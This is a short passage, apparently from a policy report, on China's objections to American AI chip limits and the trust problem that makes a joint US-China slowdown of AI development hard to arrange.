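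China's objections have been to American limits on Chinese development. Its foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November chip rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same state newspaper had dismissed Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold China back. These objections point to a difficulty with slowing down together, though they are not quite a government refusal to do so. A joint limit at today's level would preserve the American lead in AI, and China would have to trust the United States not to use that lead. If the limit instead let China catch up before both stopped, the United States would have to give up the lead that Bessent called its best defence.
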